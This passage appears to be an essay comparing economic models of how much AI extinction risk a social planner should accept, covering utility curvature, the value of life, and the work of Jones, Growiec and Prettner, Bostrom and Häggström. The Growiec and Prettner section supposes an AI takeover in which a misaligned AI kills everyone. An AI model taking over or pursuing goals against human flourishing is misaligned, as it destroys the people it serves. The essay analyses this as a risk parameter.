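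The limit depends on a person's consumption, c, and equals 1/[1 + (γ − 1)·v(c)], where v(c) is the value of a year of life at that consumption. With γ = 2, the limit is 1.4% for someone consuming $400,000 a year, 7% at $80,000 and 29% at $20,000. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing than the rich to risk their lives for much higher living standards. At $5,700 the limit reaches 100%, because the model values a year of life at that consumption at zero.

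A higher γ makes a person turn down more gambles for riches, but it can reduce how much they would give up to avoid a risk of death, because cuts in consumption hurt them more. To eliminate a 10% risk of dying, a person on $40,000 a year would give up 45% of their consumption for life under log utility, 37.5% with γ = 2 and 33% with γ = 3.

All of these figures apply a trade-off measured on small risks to risks of several percent or more. That is legitimate only if the harm from a risk of death is proportional to its size, as it is in expected utility, where p multiplies u(c). Córdoba and Ripoll (2013) object to this proportionality in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*. Under expected utility, adding one percentage point to a patient's chance of survival is worth the same whether the chance was 5% or 95%, but they find it more intuitive that the point is worth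 more when the chance is low. If they are right, the first few points of survival that a healthy person gambles away matter less than later ones. A value of life measured on small risks then understates the harm of large ones, and the limits of 1/7 and 1/13 are too high.

### Why the value of life rises with income

When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while an extra year of life does not lose value in the same way. It rises faster when γ is higher. If consumption doubles from $40,000 to $80,000, v rises from 6 to 6.7 under log utility (γ = 1), to 13 with γ = 2 and to 25.5 with γ = 3.

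Hall and Jones used this effect to explain why the health share of total US spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their simplest model, a planner divides income between health care and other consumption. At the best division, the ratio of health spending to other consumption is v(c) multiplied by the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. As incomes grow, v(c) rises, and the health share should rise too unless that percentage falls faster than v(c) rises.

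Hall and Jones chose the constant so that the life of an American in their late thirties was worth $3 million. With γ = 2, raising that value to $5 million raised the constant from 26 to 42.7. Their constants use different units from Jones's, so 26 is not comparable with 7. In most of their simulations the best health share passes 30% by the middle of this century, but when γ is close to 1 it declines slowly. In an earlier working paper, Jones applied the idea to growth. He found that for many standard utility functions, including log utility, safety eventually takes priority over growth, and that the best growth rate can fall to zero.

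Because v(c) rises so fast, it gives strange results at high incomes. With γ = 3, someone on $400,000 a year would value a year of life at about 650 years of consumption, or $260 million. If they had 40 years left, they would pay about $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, roughly the risk of a long car journey. With γ = 2 the figure is about $1,100, and under log utility $133.

Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, applied the method to whole countries. Inequality between countries had not fallen by the 1990s when measured by income per person alone, but it had when they also counted gains in longevity. This comparison requires valuing extra years of life in places where people consume a small fraction of what Americans do, and so at incomes far below the one at which economists usually fit the constant.

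### Lives that score below death

Break-even consumption is the level at which u(c) is zero. Under log utility, 6 + log c = 0 gives c = e^−6, about 0.25% of today's consumption, or $99 a year. With γ = 2, 7 − 1/c = 0 gives c = 1/7, or $5,700. With γ = 3, 6.5 − 1/(2c²) = 0 gives c = 0.277, or $11,100. Per day, the three levels are 27 cents, $16 and $30. Most people alive today consume less than $30 a day, so with γ = 3 most lives today count as worse than death in the model.

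The anomaly also appears in rich countries. With γ = 3, the fitted scale implies that an American on $40,000 a year would rather die than pay for a life-saving operation that left them $11,000 a year to live on. Few Americans seem likely to make that choice, but the fit doesn't rule it out because it uses only the trades that people make close to $40,000.

As a fraction of today's consumption, the general formula for the break-even level is

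[1 + (γ − 1)·v(1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

Weitzman's floor D has the same form, with λ in place of v(1). His λ of 100 is much larger than 6 because it values a person's whole remaining life relative to one year's consumption, while v(1) values only one year of life. His floor of $400 with γ = 2 is therefore the lowest consumption a person would accept for a single year in order to keep all the later ones, whereas $5,700 is the level at which living permanently is no better than dying.

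A constant ū therefore has the same effect on gambles with death as a floor at the break-even level. Raising the break-even fraction to the power γ − 1 gives 1/7 and 1/13 again. But a floor makes every lower level of consumption exactly as bad as death, while with ū a living person's utility keeps falling below zero, so someone surviving on $3,000 a year would be worse off than if they were dead.

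Rosen had already described the break-even level, which he called minimum survival consumption, and he found a second oddity just above it. In his model people pool their wealth, so survivors share what the dead leave. Suppose that each person has savings that support $8,000 a year, and that γ is 2. Each life then has a utility of 2. If they all take a 30% risk of death, the survivors can consume about $11,400 a year, which has a utility of 3.5. Expected utility is 70% of that, or 2.45, so they prefer the gamble even though each would rather live on $8,000 than be dead. Any group with less than $11,400 a year each would also prefer to take some risk of death. At $11,400, a year of life is worth one year's consumption.

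This result depends on the dead leaving something behind. A worker's future wages disappear when the worker dies, so survivors have nothing to share. For a person who lives entirely on wages, Rosen's formula gives a positive value of life as long as consumption is above $5,700. The anomaly between $5,700 and $11,400 is therefore mainly a problem for people who live on savings. The value for a worker on $8,000 is still low. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth $3,200, less than half of what the worker would earn in it. Córdoba and Ripoll treat lost income as a natural lower bound on the value of life, but Rosen argues that there is no such bound in theory.

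### Evidence from poor countries, and ways out

Córdoba and Ripoll make the fullest case against the method. They report that Becker and colleagues' break-even level is slightly below a dollar a day, which implies that more than a billion people would be better off dead. When a year of life has negative value, a fall in life expectancy counts as a gain in welfare. In Córdoba and Ripoll's calibration of the standard model, Rwanda's welfare falls between 1990 and 2005, although average income rose and life expectancy increased by 16 years after the end of the war.

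They counter this with data on wages. Indian manufacturing workers in 1990 earned $778 a year on average, and estimates based on the extra pay for dangerous jobs put the value of a life at around $1 million. With Jones's γ of 2, a year of such a worker's life has a negative value. Under log utility, a year is worth about two years' consumption, or $1,600 if the worker spends everything, so 40 years are worth $64,000, about a sixteenth of the estimate. The estimate looks high, since $1 million is nearly 1,300 years of pay and jobs differ in more than their danger. Still, for γ = 2 to be right, the true value would have to be negative, not just smaller than the estimate.

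One defence is that modellers need the function to work only over the range they study. Hall and Jones ask for a constant large enough to keep utility positive at the relevant levels of consumption. A model of an average American who either dies or becomes richer never uses the part of the curve below $40,000, so the limit of 1/7 holds whatever the curve's value at $5,000. The defence is sound for that gamble, but it does not help a planner who adds up the utility of everyone in the world, or a modeller of an AI race in which some outcomes leave the survivors poor.

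Expected growth makes the result less severe for some people. Someone on $4,000 a year scores −3 with γ = 2, but if their consumption grows by 2% a year, it passes the break-even level after about 18 years, and the years after that can outweigh the earlier ones. The effect is largest for the young and disappears where incomes stagnate, as they did in many poor countries between 1970 and 2005.

A modeller can also lower the break-even level directly, but with γ fixed this raises the value of life in rich countries too. To bring it down to a dollar a day with γ = 2, they have to value a year of life at about 109 years of consumption for an American on $40,000 a year. That is $4.3 million for one year and about $174 million for 40 years, while Córdoba and Ripoll give a range of $4 million to $9 million for a whole life. Log utility avoids this conflict because its break-even level of $99 a year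 is below what almost anyone lives on. But under log utility, a large enough gain justifies almost any risk of death.

A modeller can also change only the part of the curve that causes trouble. Suppose γ is 2 above $20,000 a year and 1 below it, with the two pieces joined smoothly. The value of a year of life at $40,000 is still 6 and the largest acceptable risk is still 1/7, but the break-even level falls from $5,700 to about $1,600. If γ is 0.5 below $20,000, utility never drops under 1, so every life scores higher than death. Both curves fit the data on Americans near $40,000 as well as the original does.

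Córdoba and Ripoll reject such repairs because the repairs would make poor people less averse to risk than rich people, which they consider contrary to the evidence. They add that the repairs leave v(c) rising with income, whereas poorer people value their lives more relative to their income in the comparisons they cite, both across countries and among individuals in the United States. Hall and Jones, however, cite studies of the same countries over time, in which the value of life grew about twice as fast as income, as expected with γ near 2. Córdoba and Ripoll's own solution is to drop expected utility and use one parameter for the risk of death and another for spreading consumption over time, which lets them set the break-even level at zero without making death infinitely bad.

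## How much extinction risk do published models accept?

Jones applied the scale described above to AI, with death at zero and a year of life worth six years of consumption. He built one model of how long to keep using a dangerous technology and another of whether to adopt it at all.

### Jones's two models

In the first model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that people run it, and each year of running it carries a fixed chance δ of killing everyone. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who maximises total welfare, chooses the number of years, T. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT) and then consumes e^(gT) times today's level forever, where g is the growth rate. Otherwise everyone dies and scores zero. Expected welfare is

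e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT)) · N/ρ

where N is the population and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Both multiply every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g but carries a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c). The planner should therefore stop when v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the planner runs the AI until v(c) rises from six to ten.

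Under log utility, v(c) rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of 2.7, so a rise of 4 requires consumption to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. For comparison, Jones notes that US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 once consumption is 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

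If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The planner's decision changes at a yearly risk of 1.67%, which is a narrow margin given that Jones describes both of his yearly risks as "completely made up".

Under log utility, the planner accepts more total risk when the technology is safer. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly risk.

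These are the risks that the planner would choose. The planner would accept larger ones if the only choice were between no AI and a fixed number of years of it. With log utility and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the planner would accept up to about 95 years of AI, which carries a 61% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the limit is about ten years, and the chance of extinction is 9.5%.

Jones's second model calculates a limit of this kind directly, so it doesn't require a guess at the yearly risk. The planner decides once whether to adopt AI. Consumption grows forever by 2% a year without AI and 10% a year with it, but adopting AI may kill everyone immediately. The extinction cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which the planner still adopts. Jones sets the effective discount rate at 2%, half for impatience net of births and half for the ordinary yearly chance of dying.

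With γ = 2 and today's consumption as the unit, utility is 7 − 1/c. If everyone lived at the ceiling of 7 forever, discounted welfare per person would be 7/0.02, or 350. Because people take time to get rich, welfare is 325 with 2% growth and about 341.7 with the 10% growth AI brings. AI therefore raises welfare by only about 17, while extinction would lose all 341.7. The highest extinction risk the planner accepts is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

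Log utility has no ceiling. Welfare is 350 without AI and 550 with it, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 36%. Jones reports 35% because he uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility.

| γ | First model: total risk the planner chooses, at 1% a year | Second model: cutoff for 10% growth | Second model: cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 33% | 35% | 93% |
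| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The last column supposes that AI delivers infinite consumption immediately. With γ = 2, welfare then reaches its ceiling of 350, and the cutoff rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones's formula for this case is

1/[1 + (γ − 1)·v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)·g₀/r]

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. The first factor is 1/7 for γ = 2 and 1/13 for γ = 3, the same limits that apply to a person who gambles their life for unlimited riches. The second factor is smaller than one because people would get richer without AI too. At 2% growth it halves the cutoff for γ = 2. If the alternative to AI were permanent stagnation, the planner would accept the full 1/7.

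The 93% cutoff also depends on setting γ to 1.01. If γ is 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on γ above 1.

All these figures are based only on gains in consumption. If AI also halved ordinary mortality, the cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 would rise to between 25% and 30%. The calculations also assume that the decision is now or never. Jones points out that waiting or spending on safety might lower the risk first, and that calculations like his apply once the risk can't fall any further. A planner who would accept a 4.9% risk today should still wait a year if waiting cut the risk to 2%.

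### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question and get far smaller numbers when γ is above 1. They assume that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by between 5% and 40% a year with one. But an AI that takes over may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with human flourishing, in which case everyone dies at once.

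The table shows their results for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column covers a different case, in which extinction is certain but comes later.

| γ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any, short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

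Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as the realistic value of γ. The cutoff for that case is 0.28%, according to their table (which lists it as a probability, 0.0028), their discussion section and a recalculation from their formulas. One passage in the April 2026 version misstates it as 0.0028% by adding a percent sign to the probability.

The two columns give the same information. With 3% discounting and γ = 1.5, welfare after year 196 makes up 0.28% of total discounted welfare, so the planner is indifferent between certain extinction in 196 years and a 0.28% risk of losing everything. Under log utility, 45% of discounted welfare comes after year 42, because utility keeps rising as consumption grows.

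Discounting also explains why the planner accepts more risk from an AI that starts out well aligned but can't correct its goals later. For extinction 50 years after takeover, the planner with γ = 1.5 accepts a probability of up to 1.2%, about four times the cutoff for immediate extinction. But Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner should never build the AI if the extinction risk keeps rising as people get richer.

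When γ is 1.5 or higher, the cutoff for immediate extinction is strict whatever the growth rate or discount rate. Across all the combinations tested, it never exceeds about 0.3% with γ = 1.5, or one in 75,000 with γ = 2. Under log utility, it ranges from 5.5% to 91%.

In their table, cutting the discount rate from 5% to 0.2% raises the cutoff for 30% growth from 34% to 88% under log utility, but lowers it from 0.0013% to 0.0002% with γ = 2. They write that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk because the riches that come later count for more, which fits the log case but not γ = 2. With γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, so fast growth only brings people close to the maximum sooner, and that gain is soon over. Extinction loses every later year, and a patient planner gives those years more weight.

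The results for γ = 0.7 need caution because they depend on which option has infinite welfare. At 3% discounting and growth of 10% or more, utility grows at least as fast as discounting shrinks it, so welfare with a safe AI is infinite and the planner builds at any risk. At a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without the AI, and the two options can't be compared. But if building makes extinction certain at some date, however distant, this planner never builds, because welfare would then be finite with the AI and infinite without it.

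### Where the gap comes from

With γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of 4.9%, compared with 0.001% for Growiec and Prettner's. Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth and discount the future more, which should both make their planner more willing to gamble. The difference must therefore come from the value each planner places on a life.

Under log utility, their cutoff reduces to

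(g_AI − g) / (ρ·log C₀ + g_AI)

where g_AI is growth after a takeover, g is growth without one and C₀ is today's consumption. For 30% growth and 3% discounting, the published cutoff is 0.4536. Solving for C₀ gives about 47,000, and other entries in the log table give the same number. It also reproduces their cutoffs for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2.

The paper does not state this figure of 47,000, and it gives no dollar amount for today's consumption or for its subsistence threshold of 1. But 47,000 is close to Jones's $40,000 a year for the average American, so consumption is most likely in dollars a year. The model would then equate death with living on one dollar a year. If today's consumption means the world average, which is much lower, the threshold is between a few cents and a few tens of cents a year.

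The threshold determines the value of life. On Growiec and Prettner's scale, with C₀ at 47,000, v(C₀) is 10.8 under log utility, about 430 with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2. Converting these to dollars and multiplying by 40 remaining years values a life at roughly $20 million, $800 million and $88 billion, respectively. The log-utility value is about twice Jones's figure of $10 million. The value with γ = 2 implies that someone would give up 4.5% of their consumption for the rest of their life, about $2,100 a year, to avoid a single one-in-a-million chance of dying, although people routinely take risks of that size for much less.

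The next table separates the effect of the value of life from the effects of the other settings. The columns headed "v = 6" set the constant so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Those headed "$1" use Growiec and Prettner's threshold with today's consumption at 47,000. Jones's settings are 10% growth with AI, 2% growth without it and a 2% discount rate. Growiec and Prettner's, in the same order, are 30%, 1.75% and 3%.

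| γ | Jones's settings, v = 6 | Jones's settings, $1 | Growiec and Prettner's settings, v = 6 | Growiec and Prettner's settings, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 25% | 59% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.18% | 16% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.0007% | 7.8% | 0.001% |

With γ = 2, switching from Jones's settings to Growiec and Prettner's raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.8%. Then setting the point at which life is worth the same as death to $1 divides the cutoff by nearly 7,000. Jones's own formula gives a similar drop, from 4.9% to about 0.0007% for γ = 2, if v is 47,000 instead of 6.

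The tolerable risk falls so steeply because utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, today's utility is v and the maximum is v + 1. A planner with v = 6 risks losing six units to gain at most one, while a planner with v = 47,000 risks losing 47,000 for the same maximum gain. The tolerable risk is therefore almost inversely proportional to v.

Under log utility, the gain from AI is large, and v affects only how much welfare extinction would destroy. In Jones's second model, growth adds 50 to discounted welfare without AI and 250 with it, whatever v is. Raising v from 6 to 10.8 increases the rest of discounted welfare from 300 to 538, which lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk from 36% to 25%.

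This results from a choice about what to hold fixed when γ changes. Jones holds the value of a year of life fixed and lets break-even consumption change, while Growiec and Prettner do the reverse.

Much of the extreme sensitivity to risk aversion that Growiec and Prettner report comes from this. In their published figures, going from log utility to γ = 2 cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of about 39,000. If the value of a year of life stays at six, the same change cuts it by a factor of about 7.5, from 59% to 7.8%. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but it no longer reduces the tolerable risk to almost zero.

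Growiec and Prettner say that dividing consumption by the subsistence level makes their utility function independent of the units of measurement. The division does cancel the currency, but a modeller still has to choose the subsistence level. With today's consumption at $47,000, raising that level from $1 to $1,000 a year (about $2.70 a day) raises their cutoff for extinction risk from 0.001% to about 1.2% for γ = 2, from 0.28% to 9% for γ = 1.5, and from 45% to 68% under log utility. If $1,000 is a more believable subsistence level than $1, their figures for γ above 1 are far too strict.

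Their scale has one advantage over Jones's, in that it never rates a living person as worse off than dead. But nobody in either model becomes poor, so this doesn't affect the cutoff. The value of life at today's consumption affects it directly, so Jones's fit is the better guide for this gamble.

Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion, that humanity spends far too little on AI safety, still holds after the correction. They calculate what share of consumption people who already enjoy 30% growth would give up, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The share is 87.5% under log utility, still 80% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and 88% with γ = 2. When consumption is rising that fast, growth soon makes up for even a very large cut, so people can afford to give up a great deal to survive.

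### Two other ways of valuing life

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of output should go to making AI safer. He starts by valuing a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of output a year.

That calculation leaves out whether the spending works. In the full model, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending times the size of the risk times the value of the rest of a life. Jones measures effectiveness as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and puts the value of a life at at least 180 times a year's consumption. Even with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.1 × 0.001 × 180, or 1.8%.

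Jones then ran 10 million simulations with γ = 2, drawing the risk from 0% to 2% and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of safety spending averaged 8% of output. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or because spending could do little to reduce it. These figures leave out the value of future generations. The value of a life is a dollar amount based on observed behaviour, so changing γ can't multiply it by thousands.

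In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study a planner who can give up some consumption each year to make technology safer. The value of life rises with income, so the planner spends more on safety as people get richer. The yearly risk of catastrophe can therefore rise at first and later fall, even though each new technology is more dangerous than the last. If marginal utility falls quickly enough as consumption rises, the risk falls so fast that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

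The same effect appears in Jones's first model, where the planner refuses to run the AI if the yearly risk exceeds g/v. With γ = 2, the limit is 1.67% for a society that consumes $40,000 per person and 0.77% for one that consumes $80,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that a trade-off between growth and survival is usually illusory, because faster progress shortens the time that humanity spends at dangerous levels of technology. This seems to count against Jones. Their argument is strongest when the danger comes from having a technology, as with nuclear arsenals, so that each year at that level adds risk. It is weaker when the danger comes from developing the technology. If each new experiment carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, then doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and only giving up the most advanced ones lowers it. Jones's second model has a risk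 of this kind, taken once when the technology is adopted, so faster progress doesn't remove the need for a cutoff.

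## Is extinction only the sum of individual deaths?

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, treats extinction as the sum of the deaths of everyone alive. He notes that his planner is therefore indifferent between a 10% chance that everybody dies and the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that a model that reflected this could have lower cutoffs.

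In Jones's models, welfare is proportional to population, so the same expected number of deaths is equally bad whether people die separately or all at once. If 10% of 8 billion people die for certain, 7.2 billion remain. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, the expected number of survivors is also 7.2 billion.

The equivalence also holds in Jones's second model, which counts people who are not yet born, because he assumes a fixed birth rate per person. Only extinction prevents all future births, but under this assumption a population that loses a tenth of its members has a tenth fewer people in every later generation than it would otherwise have had.

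Real populations usually recover. Suppose that a population of constant size loses 10% of its members and returns to its old size at a steady pace over a century. At Jones's discount rate of 2%, a 10% chance of extinction reduces expected welfare by about 1.8 times as much as the certain death of 10% of the population. Without discounting, over a million years, the reduction is 20,000 times as large.

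### Longer lives against extinction

Even if the equivalence is right, a planner may accept much more extinction risk than the gains in consumption alone would justify, because AI might also make people live longer. Jones points out that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, whereas extra consumption only moves each year's utility closer to its ceiling.

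He supposes that AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff then rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

Nearly all of this increase comes from the longer lives. The planner's 2% discount rate includes the 1% chance of dying, so halving that chance lowers the rate to 1.5%. A constant yearly utility received forever is worth 50 years' utility at 2% and 66.7 years' at 1.5%. A planner who takes a 25% risk of losing the 66.7 years still expects 50, the same as before. With γ = 2, halving mortality without any extra growth would give a cutoff of 26%, and the faster growth adds three percentage points.

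Jones then makes the planner care more about the distant future by lowering the discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, or to 0.05% if AI also halves mortality. The table shows the cutoffs when AI delivers infinite consumption immediately.

| | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting, same mortality | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary discounting, half the mortality | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| Less discounting, same mortality | 3.1% | 0.9% |
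| Less discounting, half the mortality | 91.2% | 91.0% |

If AI leaves mortality unchanged, its advantage is temporary, so a more patient planner accepts less extinction risk, as in Growiec and Prettner's model with γ = 2. The highest acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI halves mortality, its advantage is permanent. With AI, the effective discount rate is 0.05%, and a constant yearly utility received forever is worth 2,000 years of that utility. Without AI, the rate is 0.55% and the same stream is worth 182 years, so the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to about nine in ten.

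The 91% warrants caution because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. After a thousand years there would be about 150 times as many people as there would have been without AI, and most of the welfare that justifies the risk belongs to these additional people. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births per year is fixed. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the population only once, and a planner who doesn't discount accepts a risk of up to 50%.

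In that example, the cutoff is one minus the ratio of the old lifespan to the new one, and it applies to every present and future generation. The same formula gives a far higher cutoff when the new lifespan is 35 times the old one, even if the planner counts only people alive today.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of existing people. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe.

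In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch would keep their yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limits would be 98.6% and 67%.

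These limits assume that the only choice is to launch now or never. In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety research lowers the risk, but some die during the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 11.3 years, because the centuries people could gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years.

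Bostrom then allows for people who value extra years less when they already expect many. He applies CRRA utility to quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are. With γ = 0.26, the best delay in the same example rises to 8.4 years. By launch, the risk of extinction has fallen to about 21%.

Bostrom's γ measures something different from Jones's. Jones applies γ to consumption within each year and then adds the years, so a person with no years left scores zero whatever γ is. Bostrom applies it to the whole remaining lifetime. One person could have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life without inconsistency.

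Bostrom takes his values of γ (0.15, 0.26 and 0.35) from studies of how people value length of life. Because all three are below 1, a failed immediate launch, which leaves people with zero QALYs, has a utility of zero. He doesn't consider values of 1 or more, for which his formula would give a failed launch a utility of minus infinity.

The approach to that point is gradual. With 3% discounting, the years people have left are worth 18.2 QALYs without superintelligence and 65.1 after a successful launch that makes each year twice as good. An immediate launch is then better than never launching if the risk is below

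1 − (18.2/65.1)^(1−γ)

| γ, applied to QALYs | Largest acceptable risk in an immediate launch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 0.26 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1.3% |
| 1 or more | none |

With γ above 1, the model is also inconsistent over time. With γ = 2, someone deciding today would accept no risk in an immediate launch, but would accept a 4% risk in a launch planned for next year and a 30% risk in one planned for ten years from now. The calculation assumes the AI gets no safer in the meantime. Delay makes the risk acceptable only because even a disaster would leave people with the years they lived before the launch. But when the planned date arrives, those years are in the past, and the survivors would again refuse to launch at any risk.

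Nearly everyone takes small risks of death for pleasure, so few people can have a γ of 1 or more for their remaining years, at least as those years approach zero. Bostrom's low values avoid this problem, but they do not show how people would respond to a gamble between immediate death and 1,400 years of life, which nobody has ever faced.

### What the 97% leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's restriction to people alive today. He calls Bostrom's explicit statement of the restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by attributing them to an assumption. Bostrom's calculation is meant to cover the interests of existing people, including Häggström, but it leaves out his concern for future generations.

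Bostrom takes into account that people care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. That argument applies only to people who are already alive.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like Bostrom's risks. In the simplest model, even someone with 70 years left should accept a 95% risk of extinction in return for a life expectancy of 1,400 years if humanity survives. If hardly anyone would agree to that, people either value extra years much less than the model assumes or care about something besides how long they live.

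Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. No choice of utility function answers this objection, because it concerns who is entitled to take the gamble.

Bostrom responded to similar criticism in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it could be one part of a more complex moral view and so is worth working out. The paper states that its analysis does not imply support for any particular policy.

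In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One commenter argues that, under his simplest model, it would then also be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter expects almost everyone to find this horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the original gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, is worse, since a surviving 3% could rebuild.

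Bostrom replied that the model shows only that a launch raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology progress is not, even if the consequences were the same. The commenter accepted that the 97% came from the model and was not Bostrom's own view, but argued that the objection also applies to the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, in the model without discounting it is best to launch when the risk is still 32%.

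This last point is persuasive, because the later models share the assumption that produces the equivalence. Another calculation in the comments shows how much depends on that assumption. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months, and life expectancy is about 1,120 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008 years. The risk of extinction would be about 6% after 11 years, compared with 19% after eight months.

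Other commenters defended the focus on people now alive. One argued that people's spending, voting and falling birth rates show little concern for distant descendants, and cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when the question was put in the plainest way. This is evidence that not everyone shares Häggström's preferences, though people may also spend short-sightedly because the distant future is hard to influence.

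### Counting everyone who could ever live

On the total view in ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Häggström quotes an example from a 2013 paper by Bostrom, which says that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. For this to be true, extinction would have to mean the loss of at least 10^16 lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

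Suppose that a launch gave each of today's 8 billion people the equivalent of 35 extra lives and did nothing for later generations. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, the gain would justify an extinction risk of at most one in 36,000. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people alive today, the limit for a similar gain is 97%.

But the total view does not always rule out large risks. If refusing to launch meant that no later generation could ever have the longer lives, the gain would also be multiplied by the number of future people, and the limit would return to 97%. Jones's example with fixed births works this way, so his patient planner accepts a 50% risk. The total view sets a strict limit on risk when future people could get the benefits anyway from a safer launch later.

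Delay is therefore the more useful test. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, launching a year later loses about a millionth of the total, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they lower existential risk. A year's delay is a far greater loss for people now alive, because some of them will die during that year.

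The argument for waiting weakens if each year without superintelligence carries a chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases. A planner who holds the total view should then compare that chance with how much each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI. If superintelligence could remove the other dangers and safety research had stalled, the total view would also favour an early launch.

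### Taking the log of population

A modeller can also make extinction worse than the sum of its deaths by treating value as a concave function of population, just as CRRA utility is a concave function of consumption. For example, if the value of a population of N people is log N, every halving is equally bad, whether from 8 billion people to 4 billion or from 200 to 100.

This makes the loss of the last people matter much more than it does under the total view. But it also puts extinction back at minus infinity, so the modeller needs another floor.

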